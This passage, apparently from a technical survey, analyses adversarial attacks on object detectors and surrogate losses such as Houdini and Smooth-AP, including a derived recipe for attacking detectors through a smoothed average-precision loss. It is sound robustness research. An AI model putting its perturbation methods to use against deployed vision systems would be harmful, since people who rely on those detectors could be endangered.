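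$$f_3=\mathbb E_i\left[(c_i-1)^2+\left(\frac{w_i h_i}{WH}\right)^2\right]$$

The confidence $c_i$ is the objectness times the highest class probability. The box's width and height are $w_i$ and $h_i$, and the image's are $W$ and $H$.

Two 100 by 100 pixel boxes on the same object, 20 pixels apart sideways, have an IoU of 0.667, so NMS with a threshold of 0.5 deletes one. If both shrink to 20 by 20 pixels around their centres, they only touch, so their IoU is 0 and NMS keeps both. Each now covers 4% of the area of a 100 by 100 pixel object, so neither can count as a true positive. The shrinking affects AP more than the extra boxes do. If the boxes had kept their size, the highest-ranked one could still have matched the object, and surplus copies ranked below every true positive would not have lowered AP.

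Wang and colleagues report that false positives made up 99.9% of detections and that mAP fell to 0. Their attack penalises the size of the perturbation instead of capping it, so these results do not correspond to a single perturbation budget. The attack's main mechanism depends on NMS, so that mechanism does not work against DETR and other detectors without NMS.

### Attacks on transformer detectors

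Many newer detectors use transformers, networks that relate distant parts of an image to each other through a mechanism called attention. In 2025 Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, attacked twelve of them with a method called AFOG (attention-focused offensive gradient). It keeps TOG's budget of 0.031 and its ten steps, but splits the perturbation into two factors:

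$$x'=\Pi_{x,\epsilon}\,(x+A\odot P)$$

$P$ is a perturbation that starts as random noise within the budget. $A$ is a map of weights that all start at 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two entry by entry. The loss is the sum of a class term and a box term, both measured against the detector's output on the clean image. At every step, AFOG updates $P$ with the sign of its gradient and $A$ with a normalised gradient, which strengthens the perturbation where the loss responds most. $A$ is separate from any attention in the detector, so AFOG also works on detectors without attention.

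Two variants change the target, much as TOG does. AFOG-V aims at an empty list of detections. AFOG-F removes the confidence threshold on the clean predictions and treats everything that remains as a certain object. Yahn and colleagues measured mAP on 5,000 COCO images:

| Detector | Clean mAP (%) | AFOG | AFOG-V | AFOG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 9.8 |
| DETR-R101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 11.3 |
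| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| DINO with ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 6.3 |
| AlignDETR | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| ViTDet | 54.9 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| ConvNeXt | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 8.6 |
| InternImage | 56.9 | 7.3 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| FocalNet | 58.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| DETA | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

The plain empty-list target did more damage than the general loss on eleven of the twelve detectors. The gap was 22 points on DETA, so a poor choice of loss can make a fragile detector look moderately robust. The attention map contributed less. It improved the attack by 15.1% on average, with a maximum of 30.6% on InternImage, but these are relative differences in an mAP that was already low. The InternImage gain comes to two or three points.

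Some comparisons with other attacks are less informative than they look. Yahn and colleagues claim an improvement of 82.7% over the next strongest attack on Swin. That attack left 42.3% with a perturbation budget of 0.063, twice AFOG's, but it transferred perturbations made on a different detector, whereas AFOG used Swin's own gradients. AFOG's results are mixed against TOG, which also uses the victim's gradients. AFOG left 0.50% on SSD300 where TOG left 0.86%, but on YOLOv3 it left 2.28% (2.62% in the paper's text) against TOG's 0.56%.

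Gradients also take longer to compute as detectors grow. Ten steps took 1.45 seconds per image on the smallest DETR and 54 seconds on EVA, which has over a billion parameters. Gradient attacks still need less computation than query-based searches such as PRFA and GARSDC. GARSDC can take more than 3,000 iterations.

AFOG measures its loss against the detector's own clean predictions, although mAP compares detections with the ground truth. *Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2023) tests the effect of this substitution. Its attack, LGP, selects the candidates that belong to each object, pushes their class scores towards the background and distorts their size and position. On the TOOD detector, LGP lowered mAP50, the mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, from 51.8% to 5.9% when it took the objects from the ground truth, and to 2.1% when it took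 them from the clean predictions. On S²A-Net, a detector for aerial images, switching from the ground truth to clean predictions lowered the result after the attack from 5.2% to 4.3%.

So the reference further from the definition of mAP produced the lower mAP. Li, Xue and colleagues mention this in a footnote but don't explain it. One possible reason is that an object the detector already misses has no AP left to lose, so any perturbation aimed at it is wasted. Results from two detectors are weak evidence for a general rule, but they do mean that an attacker may not need annotations.

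### Boxes that replace the ones removed

Even when an attack succeeds on every box it targets, the detector can still find the object through another box. In the street photograph, lowering the score of the car's 0.95 box lets the 0.88 box through NMS. Xie and colleagues found the same problem at the region proposal stage. After DAG changes the image, the region proposal network proposes different regions, and the detector may classify these correctly even though it now misclassifies all the original ones. Li, Xue and colleagues also describe a second-best box appearing beside the attacked one between steps.

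The usual solution is to attack the candidates before NMS rather than the detections after it. An attack on the final list lowers only $\max_j s_j$, the highest score on the car. It doesn't target the 0.88 box until the first box's score has fallen below 0.88, and it targets the 0.70 box even later, so ten steps may not be enough to remove all three. An attack on the sum of the candidate scores, $\sum_j s_j$, lowers all three from the start.

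For DAG, Xie and colleagues raised the NMS threshold inside the region proposal network from 0.70 to 0.90, which increased the average number of proposals per image from about 300 to about 3,000. They kept the proposals that overlapped an object with an IoU above 0.1 and scored above 0.1 for that object's class. Almost any box the detector might later propose then lies within a few pixels of one that DAG has attacked, so the error tends to carry over. The attacked detectors' mAP fell as the number of proposals grew.

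Attacking more candidates does not always work better. By default, LGP follows ten boxes per object, five chosen for their overlap with it and five for their scores, and finds the closest matches again at every step. This selection reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP50 to 1.5%, compared with 3.1% when attacking all of the roughly 2,000 candidates and 3.2% when attacking only the boxes that survived NMS. On Oriented R-CNN, an aerial detector, the corresponding figures were 4.0%, 5.7% and 9.8%. Li, Xue and colleagues attribute the weaker result from attacking all candidates to the many poor ones, which scatter the perturbation. They add that the attack focuses on objects with many proposals at the expense of objects with few. An unweighted sum over candidates does not correct for this imbalance, whereas AP counts every object of a class equally in its denominator.

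### Lower scores in the same order

The harder objection is that an attack can steadily improve its own loss without changing the ranking of detections, which leaves mAP unchanged. Halving every score, for instance, has no effect on AP, as the earlier example showed. TOG's vanishing loss can fail in this way. Suppose that objectness alone determines the score and that the attacker could move each candidate's raw score $z_j$ separately. A small step of size $\eta$ would change it to $z_j-\eta C_j$. The higher of two scores would fall faster, but the gap between them would narrow without their order changing. True and false detections would therefore keep their original ranking as their scores fell, and AP would change only when boxes began to drop below the cut-off.

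Real attacks can't change each score separately because all candidates share the same pixels. The scores respond differently to changes in those pixels, which disturbs their order. Several of the objectives also treat true and false boxes differently. DAG lowers the true-class score only for boxes that lie on objects, so existing false positives in the background can outrank the true positives. The false-positive class loss raises the scores of false boxes directly. Losses on box position work regardless of the ranking, since a box that has moved off its object is a false positive at any rank.

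The best argument for attacking the detector's own losses is that doing so leaves little mAP. Li, Xue and colleagues ran PGD on Faster R-CNN with a loss on box position alone, without confidence scores. With a budget of 2 brightness levels out of 255, the attack lowered mAP50 from 51.0% to 14.3%. It left 5.0% at 4 levels and 2.4% at 8, which is about the budget of TOG and AFOG. At 8 levels, even a perfect objective could lower mAP50 by only another 2.4 points. Oriented R-CNN was more robust, falling from 83.3% to 50.7% at 1 level and 10.0% at 8. An objective that takes the metric into account, such as Houdini, can therefore help most at small budgets and on detectors that resist the simpler losses.

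## The case for surrogates weighted by the task error

*Houdini* (Cisse, Neverova and colleagues, 2017) builds the evaluation metric into the attack's loss. Cisse and colleagues designed this loss for structured prediction, where the output has many linked parts, such as the words of a sentence or the positions of a person's joints. These tasks have the same problem as detection. For example, a speech recogniser trains on a smooth likelihood loss, but researchers rate it by the share of words it gets wrong, which changes only in jumps. Cisse and colleagues argue that an attacker who uses the training loss can at best hope that it correlates with the metric.

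### A probability multiplied by an error

Houdini assumes that the network gives every possible output $y$ a score $g(x,y)$ and predicts the output with the highest score. It also needs a task error $\ell(\hat y,y)$, which is 0 for a correct output and grows as the output gets worse. For detection this could be 1 − AP. The loss is

$$\bar\ell_H(x,y)=\Pr_{\gamma\sim\mathcal N(0,1)}\bigl[g(x,y)-g(x,\hat y)<\gamma\bigr]\cdot\ell(\hat y,y)$$

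where $y$ is the true output, $\hat y$ is the predicted one and $\gamma$ is a draw from the standard normal distribution. Call the score difference the margin, $m=g(x,y)-g(x,\hat y)$. The probability is 0.5 when the two outputs score the same, 0.16 when the true output leads by 1 and 0.84 when the wrong one does.

The task error depends only on the two outputs, so it stays constant while the image changes slightly, and the slope comes entirely from the probability. The derivative of the probability with respect to $m$ is minus the height of the bell curve at $m$. The chain rule then gives

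$$\nabla_x\bar\ell_H=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-m^2/2}\,\ell(\hat y,y)\,\bigl[\nabla_x g(x,\hat y)-\nabla_x g(x,y)\bigr]$$

A step along this gradient raises the wrong output's score and lowers the true one's. Karmon and Keshet (2015), in *Risk Minimization in Structured Prediction using Orbit Loss*, had already used almost the same product for training, with a margin scaled by the distance between the two outputs' features. They proved that, with unlimited data, training on it approaches the lowest error that any linear model on the same features can reach. The proof does not cover attacks, because an attack changes a single image and targets a non-linear network.

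Houdini multiplies the task error of $\hat y$ by a probability, so it is never larger than that error. A lower bound suits an attacker, who wants to maximise the error, because if the bound reaches 0.4, the error is at least 0.4. An upper bound could rise while the error stayed the same. It gives a useful guarantee in training, where the aim is to minimise the error.

The guarantee holds only if $\hat y$ is the network's actual prediction. On a clean image that the network gets right, $\hat y=y$, so the task error, the loss and the gradient are all zero, and the attacker has to pick a wrong output to aim for. If that output has a task error of 0.5 and the true output scores 2 higher, Houdini equals 0.011 even though the network's actual task error is still zero. Once the wrong output becomes the prediction, Houdini is between half of that output's task error and all of it.

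Cisse and colleagues consider Houdini a good proxy because it converges to the task error as the wrong output's lead, $m$, grows. But its gradient also shrinks, through the factor $e^{-m^2/2}$. At $m = 3$, Houdini is within 0.2% of the task error, and this factor has fallen to about 1% of its peak. To do more damage, the attacker has to switch to a worse output.

A surrogate can match a metric closely and still give poor gradients. Patel, Hodaň and Matas (2020) found this in *Learning Surrogates via Deep Embedding*, where they trained a network to imitate the IoU of rotated boxes and then used it as a loss for tuning a text detector. When they trained the network only on the detector's own outputs, its values were accurate but its gradients did not help the detector. Adding randomly generated examples made the gradients useful as well.

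### Two slower alternatives

Direct loss minimisation uses the fact that an average error can have a gradient even when each individual error is a step function. In 2010 McAllester, Hazan and Keshet, in *Direct Loss Minimization for Structured Prediction*, proposed comparing the prediction with a second output, which maximises a mixture of score and error:

$$y_{\mathrm{direct}}=\arg\max_{y'}\bigl[g(x,y')+\lambda\,\ell(y',y)\bigr]$$

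"Direct Loss Minimization for Structured Prediction" compares a model's highest-scoring output with the output that scores highest after $\lambda$ times the task error is added to each score. The paper proves for linear models that, as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, the average difference between the two outputs' score gradients, divided by $\lambda$, approaches the gradient of the average task error. Only the few inputs whose top scores nearly tie contribute to this average, because for the rest a tiny $\lambda$ doesn't change which output scores highest and the difference is zero.

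An attacker has only one image, and its best outputs almost never have nearly tied scores, so the attacker must use a larger $\lambda$, for which the theorem no longer holds. Suppose that the correct output scores 5.0, a slightly wrong one with a task error of 0.3 scores 4.2, and a completely wrong one with an error of 1 scores 2.0. Below $\lambda=2.67$ the attack has no gradient. Between 2.67 and 3.14 it targets the slightly wrong output, and above 3.14 the completely wrong one. Cisse and colleagues reject the method because of this sensitivity to its settings and because each step needs a second, often slow, search over outputs. *Learning Randomly Perturbed Structured Predictors for Direct Loss Minimization* (2020) adds random noise to the scores, which makes the best output unique with probability 1 and so guarantees that the expected loss has a gradient. An attacker could average over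 such noise instead of over images, but this would require even more searches.

The probit loss averages the task error over random changes $\zeta$ to the network's weights:

$$\bar\ell_{\mathrm{probit}}(x,y)=\mathbb E_{\zeta\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\bigl[\ell(\hat y_{\theta+\zeta}(x),y)\bigr]$$

The average is smooth even though each term in it is discontinuous. Attacks that estimate gradients from queries use a similar average but add the noise to the image. Karmon and Keshet relate their loss to the probit loss by assuming that the noise changes the margin but not the predicted output, which reduces the average to a single probability. The full probit loss needs hundreds to thousands of noisy networks for a stable gradient.

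Cisse and colleagues compared the two losses on speech. The probit loss used 20 noisy networks per step, which took 20 times as much computation as Houdini. With the same perturbation budget, the probit loss caused a character error rate of 5.97%, compared with 4.50% for Houdini. Despite its higher error rate, they dropped the probit loss because listeners could tell all of its recordings from the originals. With Houdini, listeners could tell them apart 53.73% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

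### Poses, street scenes and speech

The pose experiments attacked an Hourglass network, which marks joints and other keypoints on a person, using 3,000 validation images from the MPII dataset. A keypoint counts as correct if it lies within half a head size of its true position. The network trains on a different quantity, the squared error of a heatmap for each keypoint. For street scenes, the target was a network that labels every pixel of a Cityscapes image, rated by mean IoU over classes. Cisse and colleagues measured the root-mean-square change per pixel when the attack had reached 50% correct keypoints or halved the mean IoU, and again at convergence or after 300 iterations:

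| Attack | Training loss, halfway | Houdini, halfway | Training loss, end | Houdini, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose, untargeted | 0.0048 | 0.0037 | 0.0093 | 0.0048 |
| Pose, targeted | 0.0050 | 0.0049 | 0.0089 | 0.0079 |
| Street scenes, untargeted | 0.0037 | 0.0026 | 0.0117 | 0.0095 |
| Street scenes, targeted | 0.0074 | 0.0054 | 0.0389 | 0.0392 |

The first version of the paper reports that attacks using Houdini reduced the share of correct keypoints to zero in about 100 iterations, while attacks using the training loss had not done so after 300. In the published version, the share fell from 89.4% to 0.57% after 100 iterations with Houdini, and to 24.12% with the training loss. Many of the wrong poses still looked plausible, with errors such as swapped left and right limbs.

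The halfway columns are the fairer comparison because both attacks have done the same damage at that point. Houdini needed 23% less change for the untargeted pose attack and 30% less for the street scenes, but only 2% less for the targeted pose attack. Both NIPS reviewers of *Houdini* saw little difference between the losses on the image tasks, though one found its advantage clear in speech.

The speech recogniser got 12% of words wrong on clean recordings. At the smallest budget, 0.05, an attack on its training loss raised the word error rate to 20%, while Houdini raised it to 46.5%. At the largest, 0.3, the rates were 68% and 96.1%. The character error rates at 0.05, 2.5% and 4.5%, are hard to reconcile with the word error rates. In ordinary English, 4.5% is about one wrong character in every four words, yet nearly half the words were counted as wrong. Both figures could be right only if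 almost every character error spoiled two words, as a misplaced space can.

### Where the metric enters

When there is one true output and one wrong one, Houdini's gradient is a direction multiplied by a positive number, and the task error affects only that number. PGD keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, and the pose attack divides the gradient by its length. Both operations remove that number, so replacing the task error with any positive constant would give the same perturbed image.

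This matters most for the speech result, the largest gain in the paper. Cisse and colleagues aimed every untargeted speech attack at the same wrong sentence, "Forty Two", and limited the largest change to any entry of the input. Under that limit, the step they derive uses only the signs of the gradient, so if the attack followed that rule, the word error rate had no influence on the perturbations. The gain would then come from also raising the score of "Forty Two", since the attack on the training loss only made the true sentence less likely.

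In the pose attack, the metric does affect the direction, because it determines which wrong output the attack targets. Houdini targets the highest-scoring position outside the tolerated radius. If a head measures 60 pixels, moving the predicted wrist by 20 pixels leaves the metric unchanged, so Houdini does not target that position. Squared error rewards any change to the heatmap, including changes that leave its peak in place.

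The metric also matters when an attack sums over several pairs of outputs, because their weights then no longer cancel. A pair with a task error of 0.1 and a margin of 1 gets a weight of 0.024, and one with an error of 0.5 and a margin of 2 gets 0.027. Houdini therefore weighs both how much damage an output does and how hard it is to reach, but the bell curve is narrow. At a margin of 5, it falls to about four millionths of its peak, so even a very harmful output gets almost no weight if it is that far behind.

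For each proposal, DAG already lowers the true class's score relative to that of a randomly chosen wrong class, and it weights all proposals equally. Houdini could improve on DAG only by choosing better weights or wrong classes.

### What a detection version would need

A brief search found no published attack that applies Houdini to an object detector with AP as the task error. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019) classifies detector attacks by their use of classification and localisation losses, and has no category for attacks that target the metric. *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (2021) comes somewhat closer with a loss that covers all proposals and also creates false positives in the background, but it still acts on the scores of individual proposals. The construction below is derived mathematically and has not been tested as an attack.

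Houdini needs a score for a whole list of detections, whereas a detector scores each box separately. Song, Schwing and colleagues (2015), in *Training Deep Neural Networks via Direct Loss Minimization*, supply such a score. They extended direct loss minimisation to neural networks and trained R-CNN, an early detector, on AP. Their score for a ranking $\pi$ compares every true detection in $\mathcal P$ with every false one in $\mathcal N$:

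$$F(\pi)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal P||\mathcal N|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal P}\sum_{j\in\mathcal N}\pi_{ij}\,(s_i-s_j)$$

Here $\pi_{ij}$ is 1 if the ranking places $i$ above $j$ and −1 otherwise. Sorting the detections by score maximises $F$, so the detector's actual ranking is its prediction in Houdini's sense.

The attacker also needs a rule for choosing the wrong ranking. Song and colleagues maximise $F+\lambda(1-\mathrm{AP})$. The true detections can keep their order among themselves, and so can the false ones, so the search only has to decide how to interleave the two lists. A dynamic programme does this in about $|\mathcal P||\mathcal N|$ operations. In the five-detection example from earlier there are ten interleavings, and $\lambda$ decides which one wins:

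| $\lambda$ | Chosen ranking | $F$ | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.78 | true, true, false, true, false (unchanged) | 0.367 | 0.917 |
| 0.78 to 1.33 | false, true, true, true, false | 0.150 | 0.639 |
| 1.33 to 3.6 | false, true, true, false, true | 0.083 | 0.589 |
| 3.6 to 3.9 | false, true, false, true, true | −0.117 | 0.533 |
| above 3.9 | false, false, true, true, true | −0.333 | 0.478 |

With $\lambda=1$, the attack's target ranking puts the false positive scored 0.60 first. The perfect ranking has $F=0.333$, so the margin is 0.183, the probability 0.427 and the loss 0.154. The actual error is 0.083, because the detector does not yet produce the target ranking. The gradient lowers the scores of the three true positives by equal amounts, raises the score of the false positive at 0.60 by three times that amount, and leaves the one at 0.30 unchanged. Lowering all the scores by the same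 amount leaves $F$ unchanged, so this attack does not use up its perturbation budget on changes that preserve the ranking, as TOG's vanishing loss can.

This score leaves out box coordinates, and it assumes a fixed list with fixed labels. That suited R-CNN, which classified about 2,000 precomputed boxes per image. During an attack on a modern detector, boxes move and NMS changes the list, so the attacker would have to repeat the matching after each step. Reordering the list also cannot delete an object.

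A score for sets of boxes would allow deletions. Treat each candidate's objectness $C_j$ as an independent probability, and let $g$ be the log-probability that exactly the boxes in a given set are real. If the wrong set is empty and the true set is $Y$, the difference is

$$g(x,\varnothing)-g(x,Y)=-\sum_{j\in Y}\log\frac{C_j}{1-C_j}$$

With signed steps, AP would drop out of the update, and Houdini would become an ordinary attack that lowers the raw objectness scores of the true boxes.

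The evidence that ranking-based losses help comes from training models. On VOC 2012, Song and colleagues' method reached an mAP of 48.5%, compared with 45.6% for cross-entropy and 47.6% for a hinge loss that also uses AP. When they corrupted 20% of the labels, their method still reached 40.3%, while the hinge loss fell to 0%. In action recognition, the hinge loss was slightly better on clean labels (69.9% against 69.5%) but fell behind as label noise grew. An attacker who works from correct annotations has no label noise to overcome, so the largest of these gains is unlikely to carry over to attacks.

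## The case for smoothing average precision itself

Houdini multiplies the task error by a probability and gets its slope from the probability alone, so AP remains a step function inside it. Another approach replaces the steps in AP with gradual changes, so that AP itself has a slope. Researchers have done this in several ways to train detectors and image search engines, changing a model's weights to raise AP. The papers that introduced these methods contain no attack that differentiates a smoothed AP with respect to an image's pixels. The attacks below are therefore derived from the training formulas, without experimental results.

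### A sigmoid in place of the step

AP depends on the scores only through the unit step that counts how many detections score higher than a given one. Brown, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth-AP*, replace that step with a sigmoid:

$$G(t;\tau)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t/\tau}}$$

AP then becomes

$$\widetilde{\mathrm{AP}}=\frac1{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal P}\frac{R^{+}(i)}{R(i)},\qquad R(i)=1+\sum_{j\ne i}G(s_j-s_i;\tau)$$

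$R(i)$ is a smoothed rank, and $R^{+}(i)$ is the same sum over the true detections alone. The temperature $\tau$ sets the width of the transition. As it approaches zero, $G$ approaches the step and the smoothed AP approaches the real AP. Brown and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.01 when they fine-tuned networks for image search, where the query is a photograph and each image in a collection is scored by its similarity to the query.

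A sigmoid is steepest where two scores tie, so most of the gradient comes from pairs that are close to swapping places. Brown and colleagues contrast this with the triplet loss, which adds up the score gaps of misordered pairs. Narrowing a gap from 0.8 to 0.5 reduces the triplet loss as much as moving it from 0.2 to −0.1, although only the second change alters the order. The triplet loss also gives every misordered pair the same weight, whereas the effect of a swap on AP depends on its position in the list. Brown and colleagues give the example of the ranking true, false, true, true, false, false, false, true, which has an AP of 0.729. Swapping the first false result with the true one below it raises AP by 0.083, while swapping the last true result with the false one above it raises AP by only 0.018. Smoothed AP largely keeps this difference in weight. An attacker would want the same emphasis,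 because errors near the top of the list lower AP the most.

### Choosing the temperature

Take a true detection scored 0.90 and a false one scored 0.60. The step function counts the false detection as 0 ranks above the true one. The table gives the sigmoid's value for this pair, its slope, and the smoothed AP of the five-detection example, whose real AP is 0.917:

| Temperature | Sigmoid for the pair | Slope | Smoothed AP of the five detections |
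|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 10⁻¹³ | about 10⁻¹¹ | 0.917 |
| 0.1 | 0.047 | 0.45 | 0.909 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.706 |

At a temperature of 0.01, the approximation is almost exact, but the pair has practically no slope. At 1, the slope is ample, but the false detection adds 0.43 to the rank of a detection that scores well above it, and the smoothed AP is 0.21 too low.

A tiny slope alone does not stop PGD, because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry. The problem comes when the slopes of many pairs are added together. At a temperature of 0.01, the false positive at 0.60 in the five-detection example gets nearly all its slope from the true positive at 0.50. It already outranks that true positive, so widening the gap does not lower AP. Overtaking the true positive at 0.90 would lower AP by 0.111, but that pair supplies less than a hundred-millionth of the slope. At a temperature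 of 0.1, the two pairs in which the false positive could still overtake a true positive supply just over half of the slope.

*Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* measures this trade-off in image search. It applies the Smooth-AP sigmoid to a single ranking of every query-image pair in a batch and compares this with the usual version, which ranks each query's results separately. It treats a comparison as usable if the two scores differ by less than four times the temperature, a range in which the sigmoid keeps at least 7% of its maximum slope. By this rule, the pair at 0.90 and 0.60 is usable only at temperatures above 0.075.

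In a test on one batch of 1,000 images, about 50% of comparisons were usable at a temperature of 0.1, but only about 0.04% were usable at 0.0001. With separate rankings, each correct result had only about a thousand comparisons, so at 0.0001 most correct results had no usable ones and training stalled. With the single ranking, each correct result had about a million comparisons. More than 150 of these stayed usable at 0.0001, and training succeeded. At 0.1, both versions did markedly worse because the approximation was too loose.

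A detector also produces thousands of candidates per image, but this may not help an attacker as much, because most are background boxes with scores near zero, far below those of confident true positives.

Ramzi and colleagues describe a similar failure at smaller gaps. In their toy example, a wrong result scores 0.13 and 0.14 higher than two correct ones, and Smooth-AP gives it no gradient, although lowering its score would improve the ranking. They also point out that the smoothed loss can be larger or smaller than the real one, so an attacker can't treat it as a lower bound on the damage. For example, if a true detection scores 0.50 and a false one rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the smoothed error at a temperature of 0.1 rises only from 0.322 to 0.344, while the real error jumps from 0 to 0.5.

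Smoothed AP can fall when the ranking does not change. Halving all five scores leaves the real AP at 0.917 but halves the gaps between the scores. At a temperature of 0.1, this lowers the smoothed AP from 0.909 to 0.843. An attack could therefore use part of its budget on compressing the scores, which would not lower mAP.

### Updating by the size of the error

Chen and colleagues avoid the derivative of the step altogether. They write the loss as a sum over pairs of one true detection $i$ and one false detection $j$:

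$$1-\mathrm{AP}=\frac1{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal P}\sum_{j\in\mathcal N}L_{ij},\qquad L_{ij}=\frac{H(s_j-s_i)}{\mathrm{rank}(i)}$$

$L_{ij}$ is 0 if the pair is in the right order. In the five-detection example, only the false positive at 0.60 and the true positive at 0.50 are misordered. The true positive has rank 4, so $L_{ij}$ for this pair is 1/4 and the loss is 1/12, or 0.083.

The update comes from the perceptron, an early artificial neuron that also contains a step function. Its learning rule changes the input to the step in proportion to the error in the output. Chen and colleagues do the same for every pair, changing the score difference $s_j-s_i$ by $-L_{ij}$. This gives the true positive at 0.50 an upward push of 1/4 and the false positive at 0.60 a downward push of 1/4, before division by the number of true detections. Ordinary backpropagation then uses these pushes on the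 scores to update the weights.

Chen and colleagues note that the result is not the gradient of any loss function. But if the model is linear and some setting of its weights ranks the training data perfectly, the procedure is guaranteed to reach a perfect ranking in a finite number of steps. Gradient descent on a sigmoid-smoothed AP has no such guarantee. Their counterexample has two true samples, one false sample and two weights. From some starting points, descent keeps increasing both weights forever while one true sample stays ranked below the false one, so the loss settles at 1/6 even though a loss of 0 is possible.

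The same problem appeared in a real detector. With box training switched off, gradient descent on the sigmoid-smoothed AP did not converge on VOC 2007. It worked with fewer than 4,000 candidate boxes per image, but with more than 8,000 it converged only from a partly trained model. This result may have little bearing on attacks, since an attacker always starts from a trained detector and has to worsen a good ranking rather than find one.

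Chen and colleagues do smooth the sharp step, replacing it with a straight ramp from $-\delta$ to $\delta$, because all scores are nearly equal early in training and a sharp step would make the updates erratic. On VOC 2007 the detector reached an mAP of 53.1% with $\delta=1$, 50.2% with 0.25 and 50.5% with 4. A tuned sigmoid in place of the ramp gave 53.5%. The sigmoid's shape was therefore not the reason the other experiment, in which the method followed the sigmoid's derivative, failed to converge.

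### Ranking the scores a second time

Rolínek, Musil and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing Rank-based Metrics with Blackbox Differentiation*, leave the sorting routine as it is and run it twice. The first run turns the scores $s$ into ranks $r(s)$, and the loss $L$ gives a derivative with respect to those ranks. Their algorithm then shifts the scores by a multiple of that derivative and ranks them again:

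$$s_\lambda=s+\lambda\frac{\partial L}{\partial r},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s}:=-\frac1\lambda\bigl[r(s)-r(s_\lambda)\bigr]$$

The second expression replaces the true gradient, which is zero. The parameter $\lambda$ acts like the temperature, because a larger $\lambda$ produces a larger shift, which can reorder scores that are further apart but also moves the approximation further from the original function.

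Suppose the true detection now scores 0.60 and the false one 0.90. The true detection has rank 2, AP is 1/2, and the derivative of $1-\mathrm{AP}$ with respect to that rank is 1/4. With $\lambda=2$, the shift raises the true detection's score to 1.10, which moves it from rank 2 to rank 1 in the second ranking. Its gradient is therefore −0.5, and the false detection's is +0.5, so gradient descent raises the true score and lowers the false one. With $\lambda=1$, the shifted score is 0.85, the order stays the same, and both gradients are zero.

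The method is fast because its only computationally heavy step is sorting. Rolínek and colleagues report that computing AP and its gradient for 320,000 scores takes less than 5 milliseconds. They also warn that solving the gradient problem is not enough, because once a true detection ranks above every false one, training does nothing to widen the gap, however small it is. They therefore add a margin during training by lowering each true score and raising each false one by a fixed amount before ranking.

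On VOC 2007, a Faster R-CNN trained on AP in this way reached 75.7%, compared with 74.6% without the margin and 74.2% for ordinary cross-entropy. The gain over cross-entropy was only 0.4 points with the most accurate of the four networks.

### Searching for the replacement functions

The methods so far use a replacement for the step that somebody chose by hand. Tao and colleagues instead search for it automatically, in a formula that also includes the boxes. Let $o_i$ be the overlap between box $i$ and the object assigned to it, or 0 if it has none. Their loss is

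$$L=-\frac1{|\mathcal P|}\sum_i\left[f_1(o_i)-f_5(o_i)\,\frac{\sum_{j\ne i}f_2(s_j-s_i)\,\bigl(1-f_3(o_j)\bigr)}{1+\sum_{j\ne i}f_4(s_j-s_i)}\right]$$

If all five functions are unit steps, the expression in brackets is the precision at each true detection and 0 for each false one. With gradual functions, a box can count as partly true. Suppose there is one object and one predicted box, each 100 by 100 pixels, and $f_1$ returns the IoU. Sliding the box from 20 to 30 pixels off its object lowers the smoothed AP from 0.667 to 0.538, while AP under VOC's threshold stays at 1. An attack that minimises smoothed AP can therefore make direct progress by displacing boxes.

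Each $f$ consists of five rising straight segments, and the search adjusts where they meet. A reinforcement learning algorithm proposes eight sets of functions per round for 40 rounds. For each set, a detector trains for one pass over about 113,000 COCO images, and its mAP on 5,000 other images is the reward.

With the functions found this way, a RetinaNet detector reached an mAP of 40.5%, compared with 39.2% for the better of two standard pairs of losses. Hand-picked functions in the same formula did worse, with a square reaching 36.4%, a straight line 22.9% and a sigmoid 3.2%. Replacing IoU as the measure of overlap with GIoU, a variant that gives a gradient even when a box does not touch its object, raised mAP from 38.1% to 40.5%.

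These functions suit training but may not suit an attack. An attacker could repeat the search with the drop in mAP as the reward, but at the one second per image that TOG needed, testing 320 sets of functions on 1,000 images each would take 89 hours.

### Boxes, matching and NMS

The evaluator's pipeline contains more than a ranking, and the training methods leave much of it out:

| Method | Box position | What makes a detection true | NMS |
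|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth-AP | absent, since it ranks whole images | the image shows the same class as the query | absent |
| AP-Loss | separate box loss | its preset box overlaps an object | outside the loss |
| Black-box differentiation, in Faster R-CNN | separate box loss | the detector's own training rule | outside the loss |
| Parameterized AP Loss | part of the loss | the detector's own training rule | outside the loss |

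The preset boxes in AP-Loss are anchors, a fixed grid of starting boxes that the detector adjusts to fit the objects. Chen and colleagues label each anchor by its overlap with the ground truth, regardless of where the adjusted box ends up. This does no harm in training, where a second loss pulls the box towards its object. In an attack, however, the adjusted box could move completely off its object and still count as a correct detection.

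Oksuz, Cam and colleagues tried to close this gap with their aLRP loss. It keeps the error-driven update of AP-Loss but applies it to the LRP error, a metric that also penalises badly placed boxes, so a single loss covers both classification and box position. Tao and colleagues compared the methods on RetinaNet and reported an mAP of 35.4% for AP-Loss with a separate box loss, 39.0% for aLRP loss and 40.5% for their own loss. Including box position in the objective therefore helped in training, although the two better losses also differ from AP-Loss in other ways.

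### From a training loss to an attack

To turn smoothed AP into an attack, the attacker keeps the weights fixed and maximises the loss over the pixels:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;1-\widetilde{\mathrm{AP}}(x+\delta)$$

At each step, the attacker runs the detector on the current image and matches its boxes to the ground truth to label each detection true or false. The attacker treats these labels as constants, computes the smoothed AP, backpropagates to the pixels and takes a signed step within the perturbation limit. The average has to run over all objects in the image, with missed ones contributing 0.

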